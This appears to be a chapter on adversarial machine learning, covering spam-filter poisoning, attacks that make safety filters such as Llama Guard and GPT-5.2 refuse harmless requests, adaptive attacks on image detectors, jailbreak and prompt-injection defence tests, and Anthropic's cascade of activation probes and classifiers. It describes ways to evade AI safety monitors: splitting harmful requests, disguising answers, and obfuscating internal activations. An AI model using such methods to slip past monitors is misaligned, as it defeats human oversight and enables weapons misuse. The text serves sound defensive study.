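The researchers' other defence adjusted the thresholds each time SpamBayes retrained. The attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the researchers hoped higher thresholds would still separate the two. With this defence, SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it rated almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker sent only 1% of the training emails. The owner would have had to sort the spam herself, which is close to what the spammer wanted.

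A filter can instead give less weight to words that an attacker can easily guess. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier proposal to treat common words as neutral and rely on words that an outsider is unlikely to know. This resembles the robust rule in Kenya, which gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to change. The proposal would help less against a rival bidder, who knows the trade's vocabulary.

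Large email services also face poisoning through user reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". They aimed to lower the filter's risk estimate for spam. But people also use reporting systems to get legitimate content penalised, sometimes to harm a competitor or take revenge.

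Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, recommends three precautions before a new version of a filter goes live:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from any one user or internet address.
- Run the new version alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large differences.
- Require the new version to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages correctly.

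The fixed set would almost certainly have exposed a filter that misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and it needs only one test per retraining instead of one per email. It would probably have missed the targeted attack unless the set contained a similar bid. The limit on each user would make both attacks harder, but not by much if a hundred emails from a hundred addresses are enough.

Bursztein also advises against letting user reports trigger a penalty automatically. A service can first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other signals.

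### Safety filters that refuse harmless requests

Chatbot companies use filters to block dangerous requests, and an attacker can try to make those filters block safe ones. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested this on Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They assumed that the attacker had inserted a short text into the template that a victim's software adds to every request, for instance by tricking the victim into installing a malicious template. An attacker with that much access could simply break the software, but the victim might find unexplained refusals harder to trace.

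An attacker with full access to the workings of Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97% of harmless requests, from general questions to programming and mathematics, by adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words. An attacker who could only send it queries blocked 51% to 87%, depending on where the text appeared in the request. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. When the text appeared at a random place, the attacker with full access blocked 54% of requests on the first version, 80% on the second and 84% on the third. This suggests the developers had not tested for this kind of failure.

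OpenAI's GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing at most 16% of the harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues reused a text designed for Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o refused fewer than 1%.

They also tried two existing defences on the open filters. Both made the attack less successful, but even without an attack they could leave a filter catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocking more than 10% of safe ones, which is the kind of harm the attacker wants to cause.

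*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who has no access to the victim's software. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and outsiders can write some of those documents, as on Wikipedia or a public forum. For each harmless question, the researchers added one misleading document that made the question seem risky to answer. On three sets of questions, GPT-5.2 then refused or failed to answer 69%, 76% and 95% of the questions it had answered before.

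An older attack, which relied on explicit instructions to discuss something forbidden, had largely stopped working. On one set of questions, it blocked 75% of answers from the small model Llama-3-8B but only 6% from GPT-5.2. The newer attack gives the model a plausible reason to be cautious, and different companies train their models to be cautious about similar things. In one test on the same questions, GPT-5.2 wrote the misleading documents and the researchers tried them out beforehand only on Llama-3-8B, but the documents still blocked 83% of GPT-5.2's answers.

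Li and colleagues tested six defences, and none worked well on all three sets. Rewording the user's question reduced the blocked share from 69% to 44% on one set but made almost no difference on the others. A detector trained to recognise fake news reduced the blocked share from 76% to 54% on another. The attack's main limit is that each document blocks only one question. Someone who wants to suppress answers about a particular company may need only a few documents, but disabling the whole chatbot would take an enormous number.

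*Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) and *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) report that attackers have also tried to exploit refusals, adding text about weapons to malware to make AI code scanners stop their analysis. The text raises the file's estimated risk, but the attacker still benefits if the operator treats a refusal as "nothing found". The operator can remove that benefit by treating a refusal as an alarm.

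### Overloading the people who check alerts

A filter can avoid refusing harmless requests that merely look risky by sending suspicious requests to a stronger check, as current chatbot misuse filters do. But the stronger check has limited capacity, which an adversary can use up.

Suppose a review team can read 100 alerts a day and receives 80, of which four are real. It reads them all and finds all four. An adversary then triggers 400 false alerts, so the team receives 480. If it reads 100 at random, the expected number of real cases it reads is

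4 × 100/480 = 0.8.

The team has a 39% chance of reading none of the four. If it instead reads the highest-scoring alerts first, and the adversary can make his false alerts score higher than the real ones, it will read none.

False alerts start to do damage only when the team runs out of spare capacity. The first 20 use up that capacity without affecting what the team finds, leaving none for the next 20.

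The team must also decide what to do about the activity behind the 380 alerts it does not read. If it lets that activity continue, the adversary can hide a real attack among the false alarms. If it blocks the activity, it disrupts harmless customers. The same problem arises with automated reviewers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that text planted in a document could slow an AI system's safety checks by a factor of up to 148, and that one such document could delay other systems sharing the same checker. A time limit did not solve this, because the operator still had to allow or block whatever the checker had not finished reviewing.

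The team could limit how many alerts each account can add to the queue. Suppose the adversary uses 20 new accounts to trigger 20 false alerts each in one day. If the team accepts only two alerts per account per day, it receives 40 false alerts instead of 400. This assumes that harmless accounts rarely trigger more than two a day and that the limit doesn't cause the team to discard a real alert.

The team could also create separate queues for new and established accounts. Suppose each type of account normally produces 40 alerts, two of them real. The team reads all 40 alerts from established accounts and uses its remaining 60 places for alerts from new accounts. The table shows how the two measures would work, including for a real alert about one of the adversary's new accounts.

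| Arrangement | Real cases read, out of 4 | Chance of reading the alert about the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No false alerts | 4.0 | 100% |
| 400 false alerts, one queue | 0.8 | 21% |
| Separate queues only | 2.3 | 14% |
| Limit per account only | 3.3 | 83% |
| Both | 3.5 | 75% |

Separate queues protect the alerts about established accounts, but on their own they help the adversary hide. His real alert competes with all 400 false ones for 60 places instead of 100. The limit per account helps with both problems, as long as accounts are hard to get. The adversary needs 200 accounts instead of 20 to add 400 false alerts under the limit. Bursztein writes that such limits have helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses, so the limit raises the cost of the attack by roughly the price of 180 accounts there.

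## Image classifiers that detect an attack or adapt to it

An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier call a truck an aeroplane by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see, whereas a spammer has to change words that the recipient will read. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example* and measure its distance from the original, for example as the largest change to any pixel. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photos of ten kinds of object, and many limit the attacker to changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

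Some defences estimate the risk that an image has been altered. A detector checks images for signs of tampering and rejects those that seem suspicious. A test-time defence adjusts each image, or the classifier itself, before the classifier gives an answer.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against three attackers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The first attacker did not know a detector existed. The second knew how the defender had built the detector but had to train a copy on different data. The third knew everything about the detector.

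Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. On pictures of handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of the first attacker's images. The third attacker beat both every time, with changes only 10–13% larger than he would have needed with no detector. Secrecy hardly helped against the second attacker, who beat one of these detectors 98% of the time with changes 4% larger than he would have needed against an undefended classifier.

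Another detector used the classifier's internal activity to spot altered photos. It caught 99% of those made by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, it caught only 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary photos. An attack designed to evade it defeated it completely, with changes that were a third larger but still invisible.

One detector relied on faint marks that the usual attacks left in the borders of digit images, which are almost always blank. An attacker could remove this signal, which did not exist in colour photos, by leaving the borders unchanged. Like the old cookies that Google trusted, the signal had been reliable only because attackers had not yet had a reason to manipulate it.

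The best of the ten detectors ran each image through the classifier 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged images whose labels kept changing. It caught 95% of the first attacker's colour photos. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it, but their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to colour photos had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them.

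### Why the first tests looked good

The detectors' designers had mostly tested them on images made to fool the classifier but not the detector. Such images often have peculiarities that a detector can learn, but these come from the attack method, and a different method can avoid them.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that added random noise to an image and checked how much the classifier's confidence in each label changed. Some standard attacks make the classifier abnormally confident. Others stop altering the image as soon as the label changes, so a little noise changes it back. The detector could spot both kinds, and its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then made adversarial images with normal confidence and stability under noise, and the detector caught none of them.

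*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) said that anyone proposing a defence must also attempt an adaptive attack on it, and by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included such an attempt. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences and still weakened every one. The table shows some of the results. The permitted size of the changes differs between defences but is the same within each row.

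| Defence | Accuracy on altered photos in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Several classifiers trained to differ from each other | 48% | 0% |
| Several classifiers whose answers form a code | 57% | Under 5% |
| Blending each photo with random others | 57% | 44% |
| A detector for each kind of object, plus a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| The same kind of detectors, without a separate classifier | 55% | 37% |

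Many of the original adaptive tests were too weak. Some designers had reused attacks made for older defences, and others had stopped their attacks too early. The designers' own type of attack, run for longer and with larger steps, reduced the accuracy of the defence in the first row from 48% to 10%.

The detectors in the last two rows were a harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected them to withstand attack. Their designers had built a sensible adaptive attack, but aimed to fool all the detectors when fooling one was enough. Even a careful designer can miss the best attack, so the accuracy figures in the last column are also upper limits.

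### Changing the image or the classifier

Test-time defences respond to each image separately. One uses a second network to estimate the chance that someone has altered the image, then adjusts the image in small steps to lower that estimate. Another adjusts the image until the classifier gives similar answers for two versions of it.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew everything about each defence except any random numbers it drew. The last column of the table shows how well the same classifier did under attack without the defence.

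| What the defence changes | Computing time compared with the classifier alone | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy when retested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 2 times | 58% | 52% | 54% |
| Image | 4 times | 65% | 13% | 8% |
| Image | 8 times | 79% | 67% | 67% |
| Image | 40 times | 53% | 44% | 49% |
| Image | 46 times | 66% | 61% | 63% |
| Classifier | 59 times | 35% | 6% | 0% |
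| Image | 176 times | 70% | 34% | 0% |
| Image | 407 times | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Image | 518 times | 51% | 4% | 0% |

Four of the defences made a fairly robust classifier slightly worse. The largest real improvement was from 0% to 34%, and it took 176 times as much computation. Several classifiers in the last column did much better than 34% without a test-time defence.

In many of the original tests, the designers had again attacked the wrong system. They altered images to fool the undefended classifier, then checked whether the same images fooled the defended version. In two cases, the testing software also returned the original photo by default whenever an attack failed, so most of the supposed attacks were unaltered photos.

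The slowest defence would increase computing time from a hundredth of a second to about five seconds. A service could save time by using it only on suspicious images, much as chatbot misuse filters apply their stronger check only to suspicious conversations. But an attacker could then avoid the defence just by making the image look ordinary to whatever check selects the suspicious ones.

The defence that has held up best, *adversarial training*, needs no risk estimate. Throughout training, the developer makes new adversarial examples and teaches the classifier their correct labels. This raises the minimum level of protection, since every image benefits from it. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training works poorly for large models, does not carry over to other types of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Other defences come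 with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice. The paper concludes that no current defence is satisfactory for the systems that companies deploy.

### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of a given size could use it to build a classifier that withstands changes of half that size, if computing time were unlimited. This means that noticing something is wrong with an image is closer in difficulty to working out what it originally showed than it seems.

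Suppose a detector withstands changes of up to 8. This means that it labels the original image correctly and, for every image within a distance of 8 from the original, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Now suppose an attacker changes the original by at most 4. The new classifier receives the altered image and works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label. The image is within 4 of the original, so the label is correct.
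2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 4 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. It uses the label of that image.
3. The search always finds something, because the original is within 4 of the altered image and the detector accepts the original.
4. The search may find a different image first. That image is within 4 of the altered one, which is within 4 of the original, so it is at most 8 from the original. The detector accepts it, so its label must be correct.

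Error-correcting codes use the same idea. Suppose someone sends every bit three times, so that a 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver can detect the error because the bits no longer match. But a majority vote recovers the original bit only if noise flipped just one.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes for which the best known classifier achieved 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. At that size, an attacker can turn one digit into another. Most of the 14 had not faced adaptive attacks, so the most likely explanation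 is that the tests were too weak.

The theorem leaves open whether robust detectors exist, and the classifier it builds from one may be too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 photo contains 3,072 colour values. If each can move up or down by as much as 4, the search in the second step covers up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no equally fast robust classifier did.

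Tramèr doubts the 12 claims because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. This is evidence against the claims but doesn't prove them false. The argument also requires a measure of distance for which two steps of 4 never add up to more than 8. The usual measure for a sticker placed over part of an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property.

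Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. Among those that Tramèr compared, a classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4, and a detector had 37% against changes of up to 8. The option to reject an image seems to let a defence withstand changes about twice as large with similar accuracy, which is useful but much less than the detectors' designers had claimed.

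### The same test for language models

Defences for chatbots and AI agents have repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone tries to make a model act against the user's wishes by planting text in material it reads.

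Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model that its developers had trained on known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text for prompt injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. More than 500 people took part in a contest to break defences, and collectively they succeeded in every case tested. An automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those cases.

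Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged much more legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The study shows that these defences can fail, but it provides little evidence of how often they fail in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose not to measure how hard each defence was to break. The automated attack on the detectors also had access to their confidence scores, which a company can keep private.

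### Attackers with limited queries

A real attacker often can't see inside the classifier and has to submit an image, look at the label, change the image slightly and try again. In one test of this kind, Croce and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries. The repeated queries give the defender another signal, because an ordinary user rarely submits thousands of nearly identical pictures.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this search instead of judging each image separately. The defender stores past queries and can reject a new query, or ban the account that sent it, if it is too similar to a stored one. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one such system, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading query-based attacks to as low as 0%.

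Some versions compare only queries from the same account. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries and the service bans an account after 50 similar ones. The attacker needs 200 accounts, which would cost $100 at 50 cents each. That cost may deter attacks on a shopping site's filter, but not on one that guards something worth thousands of dollars. Blacklight avoids this weakness by comparing queries from all users. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) explains that Blacklight's designers chose this approach because they assumed attackers could easily create accounts.

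Comparing queries can also cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose harmless images are nearly all alike. Raising the similarity threshold would prevent these false alarms but would also let an attacker's queries resemble each other more closely without being detected. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that adaptive attackers can keep their queries just different enough to stay below the threshold.

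In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) conclude that defences which respond to an attacker's behaviour are necessary but not sufficient. An earlier adaptive attack had beaten the Blacklight defence by learning from its rejections. Their own attacker, a program that learned by trial and error, got past Blacklight without being told when it had rejected a query, so hiding rejections, for instance by returning a misleading label, may not be enough. They also built a defence that adapts in a similar way, and it withstood the earlier attack.

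Query monitoring therefore makes manipulation harder, though nobody can say how much harder without testing it against an attacker who adapts. It also doesn't stop an attacker who practises elsewhere, like the second attacker in Carlini and Wagner's tests, who prepared his images on his own copy and needed no practice queries to the real detector. For this reason, the 2019 proposal relied on a separate defence against images prepared on another model.

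### When to choose a classifier at random

An attacker can also use a classifier's decisions to build a copy of it. Lowd and Meek showed that this was practical for simple spam filters. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) later proved the much more general result that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from data, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn to imitate it.

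The defender can make the copy less accurate by training two classifiers and choosing between them at random for each input. The attacker's best copy then imitates whichever classifier the defender uses more, and is wrong whenever the defender uses the other one and the two disagree:

error of the copy = share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree × share of the time the defender uses the less common one.

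Suppose a defender has two classifiers, one that makes errors on 4% of inputs and one that makes errors on 6%, and they disagree on 8%. If she always uses the better one, the attacker can copy it perfectly. If she chooses between them by tossing a fair coin for each input, the copy fails to match her output 4% of the time, but her own error rate rises from 4% to 5%.

In Vorobeychik and Li's basic model, the defender should toss a fair coin if

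disagreement > *w* × difference in error rates,

where *w* is how much she minds one error of her own relative to how much she values one error in the copy. Here, 8% is greater than *w* × 2% as long as *w* is below 4. Above that, she should always use the better classifier. Intermediate odds are never strictly better, because each extra use of the worse classifier, up to half the time, brings the same benefit and the same cost as the last. This differs from the example of the airport patrol, which did best by guarding the more valuable terminal three-quarters of the time.

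Vorobeychik and Li then modelled the attacks. They found that the defender should always choose between the two classifiers with equal probability when attacks are targeted, but should usually stick with the better one when attacks are indiscriminate.

The benefit of choosing between classifiers at random depends on how much they differ. In experiments with spam filters, randomising made copies of the filters less accurate when the filters had learned from few emails. With more training data, both filters became more accurate and more alike, and the advantage faded. Image classifiers can have the same problem, since an image that fools one often fools another.

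Randomness also helps less if an attacker can keep trying. If an image fools only one of two classifiers and the defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin each time, the attacker needs two attempts on average. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied was random enough to misclassify 5–10% of unaltered digits on any given attempt, so an attacker could beat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

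## Chatbot misuse filters that send only suspicious conversations to a stronger check

Anthropic tries to stop people from using its chatbot, Claude, to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains Claude to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks can get around that training, so Anthropic also runs separate filters on Claude's conversations. Stricter filters use more computing power and tend to block more harmless questions, such as those from chemistry students. In January 2026, Anthropic described a system that reduces both problems with a *cascade*, in which a check that uses little computing power screens every conversation and a more intensive check runs only on those the first one flags.

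### Why Anthropic replaced its earlier filter

The earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's messages and another to check Claude's answers. Anthropic reports that the system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that got past it. Some attackers broke a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent separately. Others got Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question.

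These disguises can make Claude's answers much worse. Claude Opus 4 got 74% of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions right with no attack, but 49% and 32% under two attacks of this kind. Guessing would get about 25%. The attacker therefore loses some of the help they wanted, like a spammer who rewords a message until it no longer sells anything. But the drop in accuracy varied a lot between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

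The first remedy was a single classifier that reads Claude's answer together with the question. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. The cascade made this kind of check affordable by using it only on suspicious conversations.

### How the filter handles a conversation

The system checks each *exchange*, meaning the user's side of the conversation and Claude's answer, in four steps:

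1. While Claude reads the request and writes its answer, an *activation probe* computes a risk estimate. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. It multiplies each of the numbers inside the model by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the user gets the answer and no further check takes place. In a month of real traffic, this happened with about 94.5% of exchanges.
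3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a stronger classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads both sides of the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses the request if the result is too high. The formula is

   final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the numbers anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many.

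An intermediate version of the cascade shows why this matters. Its cheap check was a language model about a third the size of the stronger classifier. The cheap model read everything and the stronger one read about 10% of exchanges, so the cheap model accounted for

0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10) = 77%

of the cost. Replacing it with a probe and escalating 5.5% of exchanges instead of 10% made the system about eight times cheaper. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4.

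### What the tests found

Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to attack each version. They could earn up to $35,000 for finding a single method that made Claude answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if Claude's answers to more than five of the questions each had at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

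| System | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
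| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got that much detail on all eight questions.

The cost saving is clear, but the security improvement is less certain. If the final system had been only as strong as the earlier one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been only as strong as the cascade without a probe, that chance would have been 48%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but testers learn from their failures. Anthropic also changed the rewards and some of the questions, and the systems protected different Claude models.

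The refusal figures also need caution. The 87% drop Anthropic describes is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate reported for the original system in 2025. The researchers' own version of that system refused only 0.073% of requests, and the cascade without a probe refused fewer requests than the final cascade did.

Paid testers may not be the most capable attackers either. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Such tools have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had tested an automated attacker against people on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48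 hours, while the reward programmes had run for weeks or months. A defence that withstands 1,736 hours of human effort may therefore still fail within two days of automated attack.

### How misses add up

A harmful exchange gets through the cascade if the probe fails to escalate it, or if the probe escalates it and the stronger check lets it pass. If the two make errors independently,

overall miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂,

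where *m*₁ is the probe's miss rate and *m*₂ is the stronger check's.

Suppose the probe misses 10% of harmful exchanges and the stronger check misses 2%. The overall miss rate is

10% + 90% × 2% = 11.8%.

If an attacker finds a disguise that raises the probe's miss rate to 40%, the overall rate rises to

40% + 60% × 2% = 41.2%.

Even a perfect stronger check would reduce this only to 40%. With the original figures, halving the probe's miss rate would lower the total miss rate from 11.8% to 6.9%, while halving the stronger check's miss rate would lower it only to 10.9%.

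The company could instead run both checks on every exchange and refuse whenever either one flags it. A harmful exchange would then get through only if both checks missed it, which would happen 0.2% of the time, or 0.8% with the disguise. But the company would have to pay for the stronger check on every exchange, and users would get false alarms from both.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers. This helps once the system combines their scores, because one can make up for the other's mistake, but it doesn't help with an exchange that the probe never escalates. Suppose the system escalates exchanges with a probe score above −2 and refuses those with a final score above 0. Suppose also that the stronger classifier would give a certain harmful exchange a score of 5.

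| Probe score | Escalated? | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.8 | Refused |
| −1 | Yes | 1.7 | Refused |
| −3 | No | Would have been 0.6 | Answered |

In the last row, the stronger classifier is confident enough to outweigh the probe, but it never sees the exchange.

The formula also assumes that the probe runs on every conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. The filters' miss rate for harmful requests on those platforms was therefore 100%. During testing, Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software worked as jailbreaks.

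### Why the probe flags so many harmless exchanges

Out of a million exchanges, the system escalates about 55,000 and refuses about 500. More than 99% of the probe's flags therefore lead to no refusal, by design. The designers had to keep flags rare when a flag meant a refusal. In the cascade, a false alarm by the probe uses only a little extra computing time, so they can set the threshold low enough to escalate anything mildly suspicious.

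To estimate how much this helps, suppose probe scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for harmless exchanges and at 3 for harmful ones.

| Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed | Missed if a disguise lowers the score by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 61% | 90% |
| 5.5% | 8% | 34% |
| 11% | 4% | 22% |

If the probe had to make the final decision at a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would miss most harmful exchanges even without a disguise. At 5.5% it misses few of them, and an attacker has to lower the score further to avoid being flagged. The disguise still quadruples the miss rate, so the permissive threshold makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it.

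Designers could escalate more exchanges with a moderate increase in compute. The stronger classifier accounts for nearly all of the compute the cascade adds, so if escalating 5.5% of exchanges adds about 1%, escalating 11% would add about 2%. Escalating everything would add about 18%, close to what the original system added. The right threshold depends on how much harm one miss could do. For the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, a later model, Anthropic chose a larger "safety margin", accepting more false positives in return for fewer misses.

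A permissive threshold also makes it easier to overload the stronger check with deliberate false alarms.

### Is internal activity harder to disguise than text?

Anthropic argues that an attacker can craft inputs that manipulate Claude's final output, but that its internal representations are much harder to manipulate. A plausible reason is that a model can't give useful help with a weapon unless it works out what the user is asking for, however the request is worded. If the probe responds to that understanding, the attacker can't remove the signal without also losing the answer. A tracking cookie had no such connection with being human, so bot operators could produce them in bulk.

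Some evidence supports the argument. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that harmful meaning can remain detectable in a model's internal activity even when the model behaves unsafely. Cunningham and colleagues tried their probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by testers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% succeeded, nearly as few as against the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs thousands of times as much to run.

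But those attempts were a fixed collection, and the image detectors in earlier sections also did well until someone designed attacks against them. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. This suggests it responds partly to a conversation's subject, which is easier to disguise than its purpose.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) is also direct evidence against the argument. It found that attackers can construct inputs that a monitor of the model's internal activity rates as harmless even though the harmful content is plainly there. Claude's users are in a weaker position than an attacker who can inspect the model, because they can't see its internal activity or the probe's score. But they can see whether the system refuses, and try again.

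The red-team results are the best evidence on attackers in that position, because the testers could adapt to the system. The testers had one serious success in 198,000 attempts. But they were attacking the probe and the stronger classifier together, so the result doesn't give a separate miss rate for the probe, which is the most important figure in the cascade formula.

Even a separate figure would depend on the test. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Griffin, Makins and colleagues found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% depending on how they made the test cases.

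Probes seem to make manipulation harder for people who can only send messages, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much harder. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a determined attacker can change the probe's score.

### When the model judges its own conversation

Anthropic has since added a quite different check, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

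On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment needs little extra computation because the computer still has the processed conversation in memory and Claude writes only a few extra words. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

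The 78% figure measures agreement with another model, so a conversation that both models misread doesn't count as a miss. Such conversations may be fairly common, because Claude learned to make these assessments from a more capable model's examples and, according to 凤凰网, can inherit that model's blind spots.

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high if every flagged request were refused. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. Self-assessment would flag 780 of them, along with about 9,990 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team. If an account has 100 harmless conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, its chance of getting five or more flags is only about 0.3%. An account with 50 harmful conversations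 would get about 39 flags. False flags probably cluster too, because someone who teaches microbiology will set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

This arrangement has caught large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports that the arrangement uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer and, in September 2026, a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

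Self-assessment is weak because the attacker writes much of what the judging model reads. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small separate filter may understand less, but is isolated from whatever argument or role-play persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment asks the model that has just been persuaded. A bank has the same problem when it asks a customer whether a payment is genuine after a fraudster has convinced her to make it.

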